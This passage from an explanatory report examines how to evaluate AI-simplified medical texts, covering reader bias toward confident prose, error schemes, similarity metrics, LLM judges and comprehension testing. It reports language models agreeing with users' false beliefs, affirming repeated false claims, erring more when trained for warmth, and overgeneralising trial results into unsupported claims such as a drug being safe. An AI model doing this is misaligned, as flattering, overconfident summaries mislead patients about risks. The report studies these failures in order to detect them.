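Version A also sounds surer than Version B. Hosking and colleagues provided an early demonstration that this matters, in a second experiment with 1,500 texts. They gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in simple words "as if you were talking to a child", or in complex language like an expert. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The instructions told the error-checkers to use Google or Wikipedia to look up facts. The researchers again checked a sample themselves:

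| Requested style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Unfaithful: crowdworkers | Unfaithful: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive texts and the most in cautious ones. The researchers found roughly the reverse, with about twice as many errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have wrongly chosen the assertive style as the most accurate.

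The researchers' percentages are less precise than they look because their sample of 300 texts covered five styles, with about 60 texts per style. At that size, 24.6% is about 14 texts and 12.5% is about 6, and the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for how few of the errors in assertive texts the crowdworkers reported.

The result on complexity calls for the same caution, because it rests on a comparison of about 15 texts with 11. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex texts than in simple ones, while the crowdworkers' estimates hardly differed. If the result holds, it would matter a great deal for simplification, since a hospital might use a prompt that asks for simple words.

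Readers also gave higher ratings to texts they found more confident. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect match, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which, since readers may describe a text as assertive because they think it is good. Refusals may also explain part of the link. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal will score badly. The researchers removed refusals when they compared error rates, but they don't say whether they did so for the correlations.

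The positive correlation for complexity is also hard to reconcile with the idea that readers always like easier text. These crowdworkers were fluent in English and mostly reading about news and household tasks, so they may have had little trouble with the complex versions, unlike a patient reading a radiology report.

Asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately did not fully prevent their overall impression of a text from influencing their answers. In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes swapped in a text that answered a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A good impression presumably has a similar effect, so a text that pleases readers may get a higher accuracy score.

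Readers may penalize an honest statement of uncertainty less than all this suggests. *Time for an update* (Schreiner et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which numerical ranges in news-style texts had only a relatively small effect on readers' trust in the results. A reader who sees only Version B might therefore trust it almost as much with the sentence "This difference could be due to chance" as without it. But in a side-by-side comparison, even a small loss of trust could lead the reader to choose the other version.

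### Warmth and reassurance

The older readers who gave AI versions of their clinic reports higher marks for positivity may simply have liked a kind tone. But the closest evidence on whether readers reward *unjustified* reassurance in a simplified text comes from chatbots. Warm chatbots make more mistakes, and people seem to accept more mistakes from them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher demonstrated the first problem in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. The team took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o (both from 2024), on the warmer replies and asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The team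 analysed more than 400,000 replies, according to Çıtak (2026) in *Oxford study links friendly chatbots to higher error rates*.

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without any personal remarks. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief the user had mentioned.

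To check whether the extra training itself had raised error rates, the team trained two of the models on cold, direct replies instead. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a hospital that looked only at those scores would probably not notice the problem.

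These results apply only partly to simplification. The questions tested what a model could recall, whereas a model simplifying a report is given the facts. Warmth might then affect emphasis more than facts, for instance by turning "suspicious" into "worth keeping an eye on". A hospital would also be more likely to ask for a warm tone in the prompt than to retrain a model. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted two of their models to be warm, errors still rose, but less and not as consistently. The results on sadness apply more to a patient who pastes a scan report into a chatbot and adds how upsetting the news is than to a hospital that simplifies reports in bulk.

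Storing details about a user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user during long conversations, according to researchers at Penn State and MIT who followed 38 people using a chatbot in daily life for two weeks. Models differ greatly, however, in how often they affirm a user's false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the user kept repeating a false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed it.

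Yazan and colleagues studied the second problem, how people respond to a warm chatbot. Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout and, as described earlier, saw wrong answers to some questions. The researchers chose those questions at random, so the warm chatbot was wrong no more often than the neutral one. People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could look up the answer. This study is the better guide to how readers might rate a warm simplification, although its participants were answering trivia questions with nothing personal at stake.

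### Explanations that persuade

Two studies tested what happens when an AI system adds a plain-language explanation to its answer. The task resembles reading a simplified report because lay people must judge whether fluent prose about a specialist subject is right.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a study in which 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs of skin and judged whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system also gave a verdict on each photograph and was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the verdict and how confident the system was. Others also saw an explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 model that can interpret images.

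When the system's verdict was right, seeing it raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with the GPT-4V explanation and by 8.6 points without any explanation. When the verdict was wrong, seeing it lowered accuracy by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 points without. The explanations still helped overall because the system was usually right. If people had reacted the same way to a system that was right less than about 58% of the time, adding the explanation would have done more harm than good.

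The misleading explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case the system misclassified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Irregular moles can look like that, so someone who checked each statement separately might have accepted it. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

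Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who performed well when the system was wrong. The doctors had a different and harder task, so the two groups are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that training would help. The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that technical terms may convince a lay reader to accept an explanation whose flaw a doctor would spot.

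Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried a possible remedy, which is to argue both sides. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer by DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to judge each answer and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material alongside the answer:

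| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

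False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when participants saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues also say that the other kinds of explanation increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by their own measure the rate was highest in the group that saw only the answer. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by much more, so wrong answers became a smaller share of accepted answers. Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which may be right but doesn't make their claim about the other explanations correct.

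People accepted the most wrong answers after a one-sided argument. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, for a total of about 100 judgments. The group given a one-sided argument made about four more mistakes than the group given no explanation, and about 11 more than the group given arguments on both sides. Either difference could be due to chance.

Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided one. Yet they judged 58.3% of the answers correctly with the one-sided argument and 60.4% with the two-sided one. A team that chose between the two by helpfulness ratings would have picked the one-sided argument and gained nothing in accuracy. Readers could similarly prefer Version A to Version B, which reports the bleeding as well as the heart attacks.

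### Readers who accept the trade

Some readers may knowingly give up accuracy for convenience. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) reports on a panel about people who get their news from AI systems, held by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, had interviewed 20 of these people, and all preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. According to Hagar, they knew that the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. For important stories, they still went to outlets they considered authoritative. A separate study with 53 interviews also found that people valued being able to tailor what they got.

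If this explanation is right, a high rating for an inaccurate text isn't necessarily a mistake. A patient with a normal scan may prefer 50 words that are roughly right to a full page that is exactly right, and an evaluator shouldn't overrule that choice. There were only a few interviews, and they were about news, but the explanation is plausible for low-stakes texts, and the experiments on ease and confidence don't rule it out.

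The idea that readers knowingly trade accuracy for brevity is less convincing when the omissions are serious. Hagar's interviewees knew that AI answers contain errors, but not which answers were wrong. Some judged this by cues, such as whether the AI cited an outlet they trusted, often without opening the link. They also described AI systems as less biased and better at delivering comprehensive information, which suggests they didn't clearly see what they were giving up. A reader who picks Version A hasn't decided that brevity is worth ten extra serious bleeds per thousand people, because Version A doesn't mention them. An evaluator could test whether readers would accept that trade by telling them about the bleeding and asking them to choose again.

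## Checking a simplified text against its source

To find what Version A leaves out, someone with enough training to follow the source has to compare the two texts and do more than form an overall impression. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians compared 20 German hospital discharge summaries with simplifications that GPT-4o made in May 2024. They rated each text as a whole on five-point scales. In 51 of the 60 ratings for one of the two prompts tested, they agreed or strongly agreed that the text was correct. Some still worried in their comments about incorrect or misleading information. The ratings don't show which sentences were wrong, or whether an error concerned a medicine or a minor detail, so nobody could use them to correct a text.

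### A claim-by-claim check

A more useful check has five steps:

1. Split the simplified text into single claims. A claim is the smallest statement that could be right or wrong on its own, so one sentence often contains several.
2. Compare each claim with the source and mark it as supported, contradicted or not in the source.
3. Check each claim that is not in the source against outside evidence, such as a textbook or a clinical guideline. True background can stay. A statement that the text presents as a result of the trial has to go, even if other research supports it.
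4. Work in the other direction. List the facts in the source and look for each one in the simplified text.
5. Grade every error and omission by whether it could change a reader's conclusion or decision.

The fourth step is easy to skip, because a text whose claims are all supported looks finished. The fifth requires the evaluator to name the reader and the decision that reader faces in advance. In the drug trial, the reader could be someone deciding whether to start the drug.

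The first three steps give these results for the two versions, along with the grade for each claim:

| Claim | Compared with the source | Outside evidence | Serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The drug cuts heart attacks | Not in the source: the interval of 0.47 to 1.19 includes no effect | Could not make this a result of the trial | Yes |
| A: The cut is a quarter | Supported, as the best single estimate | Not needed | No, but see the omissions |
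| A: The drug is a safe option | Contradicted: 20 serious bleeds, against 10 on placebo | Not needed | Yes |
| B: 30 of 1,000 people on the drug had a heart attack | Supported | Not needed | No error |
| B: 40 of 1,000 on placebo did | Supported | Not needed | No error |
| B: The difference could be due to chance | Supported: the interval includes 1 | Not needed | No error |
| B: 20 of 1,000 on the drug had serious bleeding | Supported | Not needed | No error |
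| B: 10 of 1,000 on placebo did | Supported | Not needed | No error |
| B, if it explained placebo: "a dummy treatment" | Not in the source | A dictionary confirms it | No error |

Two of these verdicts are debatable. "Cuts heart attacks" goes beyond the source without contradicting it, because there is no statement in the abstract that the drug fails to prevent them. It gets the same mark as the harmless "a dummy treatment", and only the later steps distinguish the two. Another checker might mark "safe" as not in the source, since the word isn't in the abstract. Both checkers would still call the error serious, so it makes sense to record the mark and the grade separately and to settle disagreements about the grade first.

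The search for omissions starts from the source:

| Fact in the source | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people in each group | Missing, minor | Present |
| 30 heart attacks on the drug, 40 on placebo | Missing, serious: "a quarter" has no baseline | Present |
| Risk ratio of 0.75 | Present, as "a quarter" | Missing, minor: the counts imply it |
| Interval of 0.47 to 1.19 | Missing, serious | Partly present, in words |
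| Serious bleeding: 20 on the drug, 10 on placebo | Missing, serious | Present |

Version B mentions chance only for heart attacks, so a reader may think the difference in bleeding is certain. Neither table shows this problem. After the five steps, a checker should therefore read the text once from start to finish and ask what a patient would take from it.

### Choosing an error scheme

If several people check texts, they need shared names for errors. The simplest scheme, by Devaraj and colleagues, sorts errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and rates each category from 0 to 2. Level 0 means no change or a trivial one, level 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, and level 2 means a change that loses it. A separate code marks gibberish. In Version A, adding "safe option" would be a level 2 insertion, and leaving out the bleeding would be a level 2 deletion. Stating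 an uncertain benefit as a fact would be a level 2 substitution.

A substitution can be as small as one changed number. In an invented example, a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 of each. The models that Devaraj and colleagues tested predate today's chatbots. Their outputs generally contained substitutions more often than the human-written simplifications used to train such systems. On Wikipedia sentences, substitutions appeared in about 27% of outputs from Access, a 2020 model, and in about 8% of the human-written simplifications. The models therefore did not simply learn this error from people.

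The scheme has two drawbacks for medical text. It compares sentences in pairs, so it can miscount content that has moved and may miss a deleted sentence that has no pair. Its levels also depend on the main idea rather than on the reader's decision. If a simplification drops "for the first week only" from a dosing instruction, the main idea survives but the patient may take too much. An evaluator can keep the three categories and replace the levels with the test in step five.

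Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, offer a finer scheme of 14 error types in four groups. Two groups cover faulty language and failures to follow the prompt. The other two cover information and simplification, and they matter most for accuracy. The definitions treat a text as a set of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Let S be the facts in the source, G those in the simplified text and I those that are important for the intended reader:

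- Facts in both S and I but not in G are a "loss of informative content", which is an error.
- Facts in both G and I but not in S are a "clarification", which is not.
- Facts in G that are new and unimportant are "out-of-scope generation", which is an error.

Everything here depends on I, so two checkers with different readers in mind will count different errors in the same text.

Vendeville and colleagues had ten annotators apply the scheme to simplified sentences from scientific abstracts, all from LLM-based entries to a 2024 competition. The annotators marked at least one error in 69% of 2,659 annotations. Loss of informative content was the most common type, at 19.6%. Contradictions of the source were at 13.5% and overgeneralisations at 11.5%. Only 0.9% of annotations marked a statement that contradicted general knowledge but not the source. These figures cover a mixed set of entries,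 some of which produced strings of random words, so they are not error rates for a good current model.

The scheme's annotation guide uses the same three examples for overgeneralisation and loss of informative content. In one, a finding that aspirin reduced heart attacks in patients over 50 but not in younger people becomes "It reduces the risk of heart attack." Two careful annotators could put that sentence in different categories. A team that uses the scheme should merge the two types or write a rule for choosing between them.

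For trial abstracts, the scheme in *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a better choice. It is built around the standard parts of a trial, known as PICO: the population (the people studied), the intervention (the treatment under test), the comparator (what the researchers compared it with) and the outcomes (what they measured). A checker rates each part and each reported result from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). The checker also marks any added information, judges whether it is correct and gives a written reason for each rating.

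Fixed slots make omissions harder to overlook. Version A omits the placebo comparator and the result for bleeding, so each scores 1. A checker who looked only at the statements in Version A could miss both.

Joseph and colleagues applied the scheme to plain language summaries of 115 trial abstracts by three models from 2023:

| Model | Average rating (1–4) | Summaries with a non-factual addition | Change in reading level |
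|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | 7.0% | 0.6 grades harder |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 31.3% | 2.9 grades easier |
| Llama-2 | 3.00 | 38.3% | 2.9 grades easier |

Alpaca was the weakest of the three models at writing but ranked as the most factual. It mostly deleted parts of the abstract and copied the rest, so it made few errors and hardly simplified anything. The ranking is now out of date, but an accuracy score still means little without a measure of how much the model simplified, because a program that returned the source unchanged would get a perfect score.

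The errors are still worth looking for. One abstract described a study of whether the drug raloxifene prevents diabetes from weakening bones in rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", which presented the research question as a finding and left out that the study was in rats. GPT-4 ended a summary about knee injections by suggesting that morphine might help "granny or grandpa". The expert accepted that the information was technically true but marked the sentence as non-factual because it was bad advice.

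### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Overgeneralisation is worth checking separately because comparing keywords can miss it. A trial shows what happened to certain people under certain conditions, and a summary can turn this into a claim about people in general.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it met any of three conditions:

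- It described a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". Linguists call such a statement a generic.
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all tested in March 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts on this measure. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differed by only one summary and fell on either side of the threshold for significance, so these figures are not a reason to prefer one to the other.

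Asking for accuracy often made the results less accurate. When the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of generalised conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers can only speculate about why. Evaluators should therefore test whether an accuracy instruction helps rather than assume it does. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, worked better. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

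Experts' summaries of 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries.

These figures count changes in wording, and not all of those changes are errors. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence linking surgery to fewer cancers counts, but few patients would decide differently because of it. Other changes are as bad as Version A. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were already receiving certain treatments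 or none. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. It omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how different readers interpret such wording. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Biomedical researchers rated the generics about half a point narrower than lay people did, and psychologists about a third of a point narrower. An expert checker may therefore approve "the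 drug reduces heart attacks" because they assume limits the sentence leaves out, while a patient may read it as applying to everyone.

Changing the tense of a claim may affect patients' interpretation less than experts'. When a generic statement was put in the past tense, psychologists narrowed their interpretation by about half a point more than lay people did. Peters and colleagues also cite an earlier study, mainly of lay people, that found no difference between the two forms. A checker can therefore usually accept a change of tense. A missing population, dose, duration or comparator is a better reason to object.

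The same study included ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated generics as broader and more credible than lay people did. When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, while 6% of the human participants did. The study did not test how these newer models summarise, so it doesn't show whether overgeneralisation has become more or less common. But it does suggest that an LLM judge could approve generics that a human checker should question.

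### Agreement between checkers, and the cost

Checkers often disagree. Researchers usually report their agreement as a kappa or alpha value, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce:

| Study | Checkers | Pay per hour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaraj and colleagues | Crowdworkers who had passed a test | $10 | Deletion 0.64, insertion 0.43, substitution 0.20 |
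| Joseph and colleagues | Two fifth-year medical students | €12 | Trial parts 0.56 to 0.80, results 0.47, additions 0.65 |
| Vendeville and colleagues | Five annotators | Not stated | Simplification errors 0.26, information errors 0.02 |

The teams calculated these values in different ways, so small differences between rows mean nothing. A low value can also exaggerate disagreement when an error is rare. In the scheme by Devaraj and colleagues, a majority of the three annotators chose the same substitution label for 95% of sentence pairs, mostly because there was no substitution to find, so the chance-corrected score depends mostly on the few difficult cases. The value of 0.02 is still alarming, because all five annotators agreed about information errors in fewer than half of the sentences, and some gave different answers when they saw the same sentence twice.

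In FactPICO, the students' agreement was 0.65 on whether a sentence added information to the source, but 0.86 on whether an addition was correct once both had spotted it. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the students looking at different things. An evaluator can reduce such disagreement by splitting the text into claims once and giving every checker the same list.

Discussion helps too, but it makes the agreement figures harder to interpret. The two students discussed their ratings of the trial parts for 60 summaries, then rated 15 more alone, and the figures for trial parts come only from those 15. When checkers still disagree, a third can decide, but a majority vote may overrule the only person who noticed an error, as may have happened with the shoulder scan reports.

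The hourly rates in the table are for students and crowdworkers, and a hospital that needs a radiologist will pay far more. Joseph and colleagues found the work slow because it requires close reading of technical text. To keep the load manageable, they left out the task of marking where each part of the trial appeared in the summary. A pilot with ten texts would show how long each check takes. If the full set is too expensive, experts could check a random sample completely, since a quick look at every text would miss more errors.

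### Why a high similarity score proves little

Many evaluators use software to avoid the work of checking by hand. The simplest programs measure how similar two texts are. BERTScore, a common example, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other.

Such scores are much more sensitive to some errors than to others. Devaraj and colleagues compared BERTScore with their human labels and found correlations of −0.75 for deletions, −0.40 for insertions and only −0.13 for substitutions. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score always fell as the errors became more severe. If Version B reported serious bleeding in 2 people on the drug instead of 20, nearly every word would still match the original, so the score would barely change even though the drug would look safer than placebo.

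Similarity scores also can't distinguish serious omissions from the ones that make a text readable. A score falls whether the simplified text leaves out the name of a city or the risk of bleeding.

In *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a 2026 scoping review, Krenn, Loder and colleagues found 31 studies of LLMs that simplified leaflets and similar texts. Automated similarity scores were consistently high, often "near identical", in the six studies that measured similarity, but accuracy ranged from 48% to 100% in the sixteen that measured it.

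The lowest accuracy figures are weak evidence of a contrast between similarity and accuracy, because they come from studies that did not measure similarity. Better evidence comes from three studies that measured both for GPT-4. Similarity was high or near identical in all three, while a measure of how many statements were correct and present ranged from 72% to 92%. A simplified text can therefore score as nearly identical to its source even when a noticeable share of the statements are wrong or missing.

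Hardly any of these studies looked for serious omissions. Six examined how much content the simplified texts kept, but Krenn and colleagues found only one that specifically rated omissions. In another, 95% of GPT-4's texts kept at least three quarters of the information. A version of the drug trial could meet that threshold by covering the size of the groups, the heart attacks and the role of chance, while leaving out the bleeding.

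Vendeville and colleagues report that BERTScore separated faulty from error-free simplifications with an AUC of 0.23, which is hard to interpret. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random pair of texts, one faulty and one error-free, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.23 means that the ranking was mostly backwards. Reversing the ranking would give 0.77, better than the 0.68 of the best tool in the comparison. The faulty texts may have been more similar to their sources, or the analysis may have treated high similarity as a sign of error. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the result without knowing which.

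### Entailment, questions and added explanations

Other programs try to check meaning. An entailment model predicts whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A question-answering metric takes a phrase from the simplified text, generates a question that the phrase answers, and looks for the answer in the source. If it finds a different answer or none, the score falls.

Both methods treat the source as the only evidence, so they penalise true additions. If a simplified text explains that a placebo is "a dummy treatment" but the source never defines the word, the source doesn't imply the definition or contain an answer to "What is a placebo?" The helpful definition therefore gets the same low score as an invented claim.

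Good plain-language summaries often add explanations that are missing from the source. For *PLAINQAFACT*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators with biomedical degrees examine 200 human-written summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews, chosen for being especially readable. The annotators classified 44% of the sentences as added explanations, and about two thirds of these had no counterpart in the abstract. An evaluator comparing systems with an older metric that penalizes such additions could choose the one that explained least.

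PlainQAFact, the metric that You and Guo developed, treats the two kinds of sentence differently:

1. It splits the summary into sentences, and a trained classifier labels each one as a simplification of the source or an added explanation.
2. For an added explanation, it searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, for relevant passages. It doesn't search for the other sentences.
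3. A language model picks out key phrases in the sentence, and a second model writes questions to which those phrases are the answers.
4. A filter removes questions that the summary itself can't answer.
5. Another model answers the remaining questions, using the abstract alone for a simplification, and the abstract plus the retrieved passages for an explanation.
6. BERTScore compares these answers with the original phrases, and the metric averages the results over all sentences.

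If a summary explains "placebo" as "a dummy treatment", the metric would generate a question about what a placebo is and, because the abstract doesn't answer it, retrieve the answer from a textbook. For summaries made up only of added explanations, using outside passages raised the AUC from 72.7% to 81.0%.

The search can also retrieve an irrelevant passage. One summary correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. PlainQAFact retrieved a passage about skin grafts, identified the square as gauze soaked in petroleum jelly, and gave the sentence a low score. The first step, classifying whether a sentence adds information, is also uncertain because the classifier learned from the labels of human annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of only 0.43.

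PlainQAFact's handling of numbers is a more serious weakness for medical results. In one faulty summary, a range of values had been cut off and ended in 0. PlainQAFact selected the word "physicians" instead of the numbers, generated a question about it, found the right answer and missed the error. It could miss a change from 20 bleeds to 2 in the same way. Averaging sentence scores creates another risk, because one dangerous sentence among nineteen sound ones has little effect on the average. An evaluator should check the lowest sentence scores as well as the average.

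PlainQAFact also can't detect omissions, because all its questions come from the simplified text. If Version B lost its last sentence, the source would still support everything left. QuestEval, an older metric, generates questions from the source as well. Those questions can reveal missing content, but someone still has to decide which ones matter to the reader.

### LLM judges and planted errors

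An LLM judge can follow instructions about omissions and added explanations, so it could in principle carry out all five steps. Early judges did this poorly. Joseph and colleagues asked four models to rate summaries the same way their experts had. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.62, compared with 0.41 for QuestEval and almost no correlation for the three smaller models. GPT-4 often gave high ratings to summaries that experts had marked down, and some of its explanations left out critical errors.

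Giving GPT-4 a smaller task helped a little. When it first extracted the population, treatment, comparator, outcomes and results from both texts and then compared them, the correlation rose to 0.63. The gain was clearer for comparators, from 0.43 to 0.49, but agreement on the results fell slightly.

Most of the automatic measures were better at ranking models than at judging individual texts. They ranked Alpaca as the most factual, as the experts did, but factuality is easy to detect when a model copies from the source. They were much less reliable at identifying which of a model's summaries contained an error, which a hospital needs to know before it gives a text to a patient.

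GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did much better in You and Guo's experiments. It reached an AUC of 99.2% on their annotated summaries and faulty versions of them, while PlainQAFact and an older question-answering metric, QAFactEval, both reached 96.4%. For added explanations alone, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and PlainQAFact 83.3%, though GPT-4o's results varied much more from run to run. Newer models may well be better, but a model used as a judge can also be biased towards fluent text, so its ratings need to be checked against experts' ratings.

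GPT-4o also wrote the faulty versions used in these results, changing each sentence to make it wrong, and errors made on purpose may be easier to spot than natural ones. On summaries that seven LLMs had written in the ordinary way, GPT-4o's AUC fell to 75.7% and PlainQAFact's to 66.1%. QuestEval did best, at 86.4%. That set had only 33 faulty summaries and some doubtful labels, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the metrics.

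Planting errors is the most direct way to find out what a metric can detect. APPLS, an earlier project by Guo and colleagues, uses fixed rules to make known changes to plain language summaries written by people. One rule replaces a medical term, such as the name of a disease, with a related but different one, so that the sentence still reads well but contradicts the original. The researchers then compare the metric's scores before and after the change. If the score hardly changes, the metric can't detect that kind of error. According to You and Guo, these tests showed that common metrics could verify content from the source but not added information, and that prompted LLMs were not very sensitive to errors in added explanations. They add that fixed rules can produce incoherent or implausible text.

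An evaluator can do the same with Version B. They could swap the bleeding counts in one copy, remove the sentence about chance from another, and replace "serious bleeding" with "bruising" in a third. In a fourth, they should add "a dummy treatment" to check whether the metric penalises helpful explanations. They should test each kind of change in many texts, since a metric may detect it in one sentence and miss it in the next.

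Human checkers need this test too. Two radiologists approved the brain scan text, which contained three unsupported statements, and crowdworkers miss far more. If an evaluator mixes 20 texts with planted errors into a batch and the experts catch 15, the experts have probably missed some of the real errors as well, so the evaluator should report the 15 out of 20 alongside the error rate.

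## Testing what readers understood

An accurate text can still mislead. Version B of the drug trial passes a claim-by-claim check, but a reader who sees 30 heart attacks on the drug and 40 on placebo may stop there and decide that the drug works. An evaluator has to ask readers questions to find out how often this happens.

### Writing the questions

The list of source facts that a checker uses to look for omissions is a good starting point, because the checker has already graded those facts by whether they could change a decision. Someone deciding whether to start the drug needs to know how many heart attacks it might prevent, how certain that is, and what happened with serious bleeding. Four questions would cover this:

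| Question | Answer from the source | Likely answer after Version A | Answer from a key based on Version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 1,000 people, how many fewer had a heart attack on the drug than on placebo? | 10 | 250, or a guess | No question, because Version A has no counts |
| Has the trial shown that the drug prevents heart attacks? | No, chance could explain the difference | Yes | Yes |
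| Which group had more serious bleeding? | The drug group | Neither, or a guess | No question, because Version A doesn't mention bleeding |
| Has the trial shown that the drug is safe? | No | Yes | Yes |

A reader who believed Version A would probably score 0 out of 4 on an answer key based on the source. If the key were based on Version A instead, only two questions would remain, and the same misled reader would get both right.

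The answer options should include "I don't know". A reader who wrongly answers that neither group had more bleeding is worse off than one who chooses "I don't know", because the second reader may still ask a doctor. If an evaluator counts both answers as wrong, the score won't show this difference.

Question writers should finish before they see any simplified version, or they may pick up its wording and choice of facts. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, wrote their questions from the original texts without looking at the model's versions, and at least two researchers reviewed each question. Readers of every version should then get the same questions, because if each version had its own, the one that left out the most would have the easiest test.

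A University of Galway trial of AI-assisted summaries offers a good template for medical reviews. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), the team planned ten questions per summary:

- two on the health problem and why the review matters
- two on the review's aims and methods
- three on the main results, including one on benefits and one on harms
- two on the limitations and certainty of the evidence
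- one on how up to date the evidence is

The total score on any such list of questions can be high even when a reader has misunderstood something important. A reader who gets everything right except the question on harms scores 90%. Evaluators should report results for the questions on risks and uncertainty separately.

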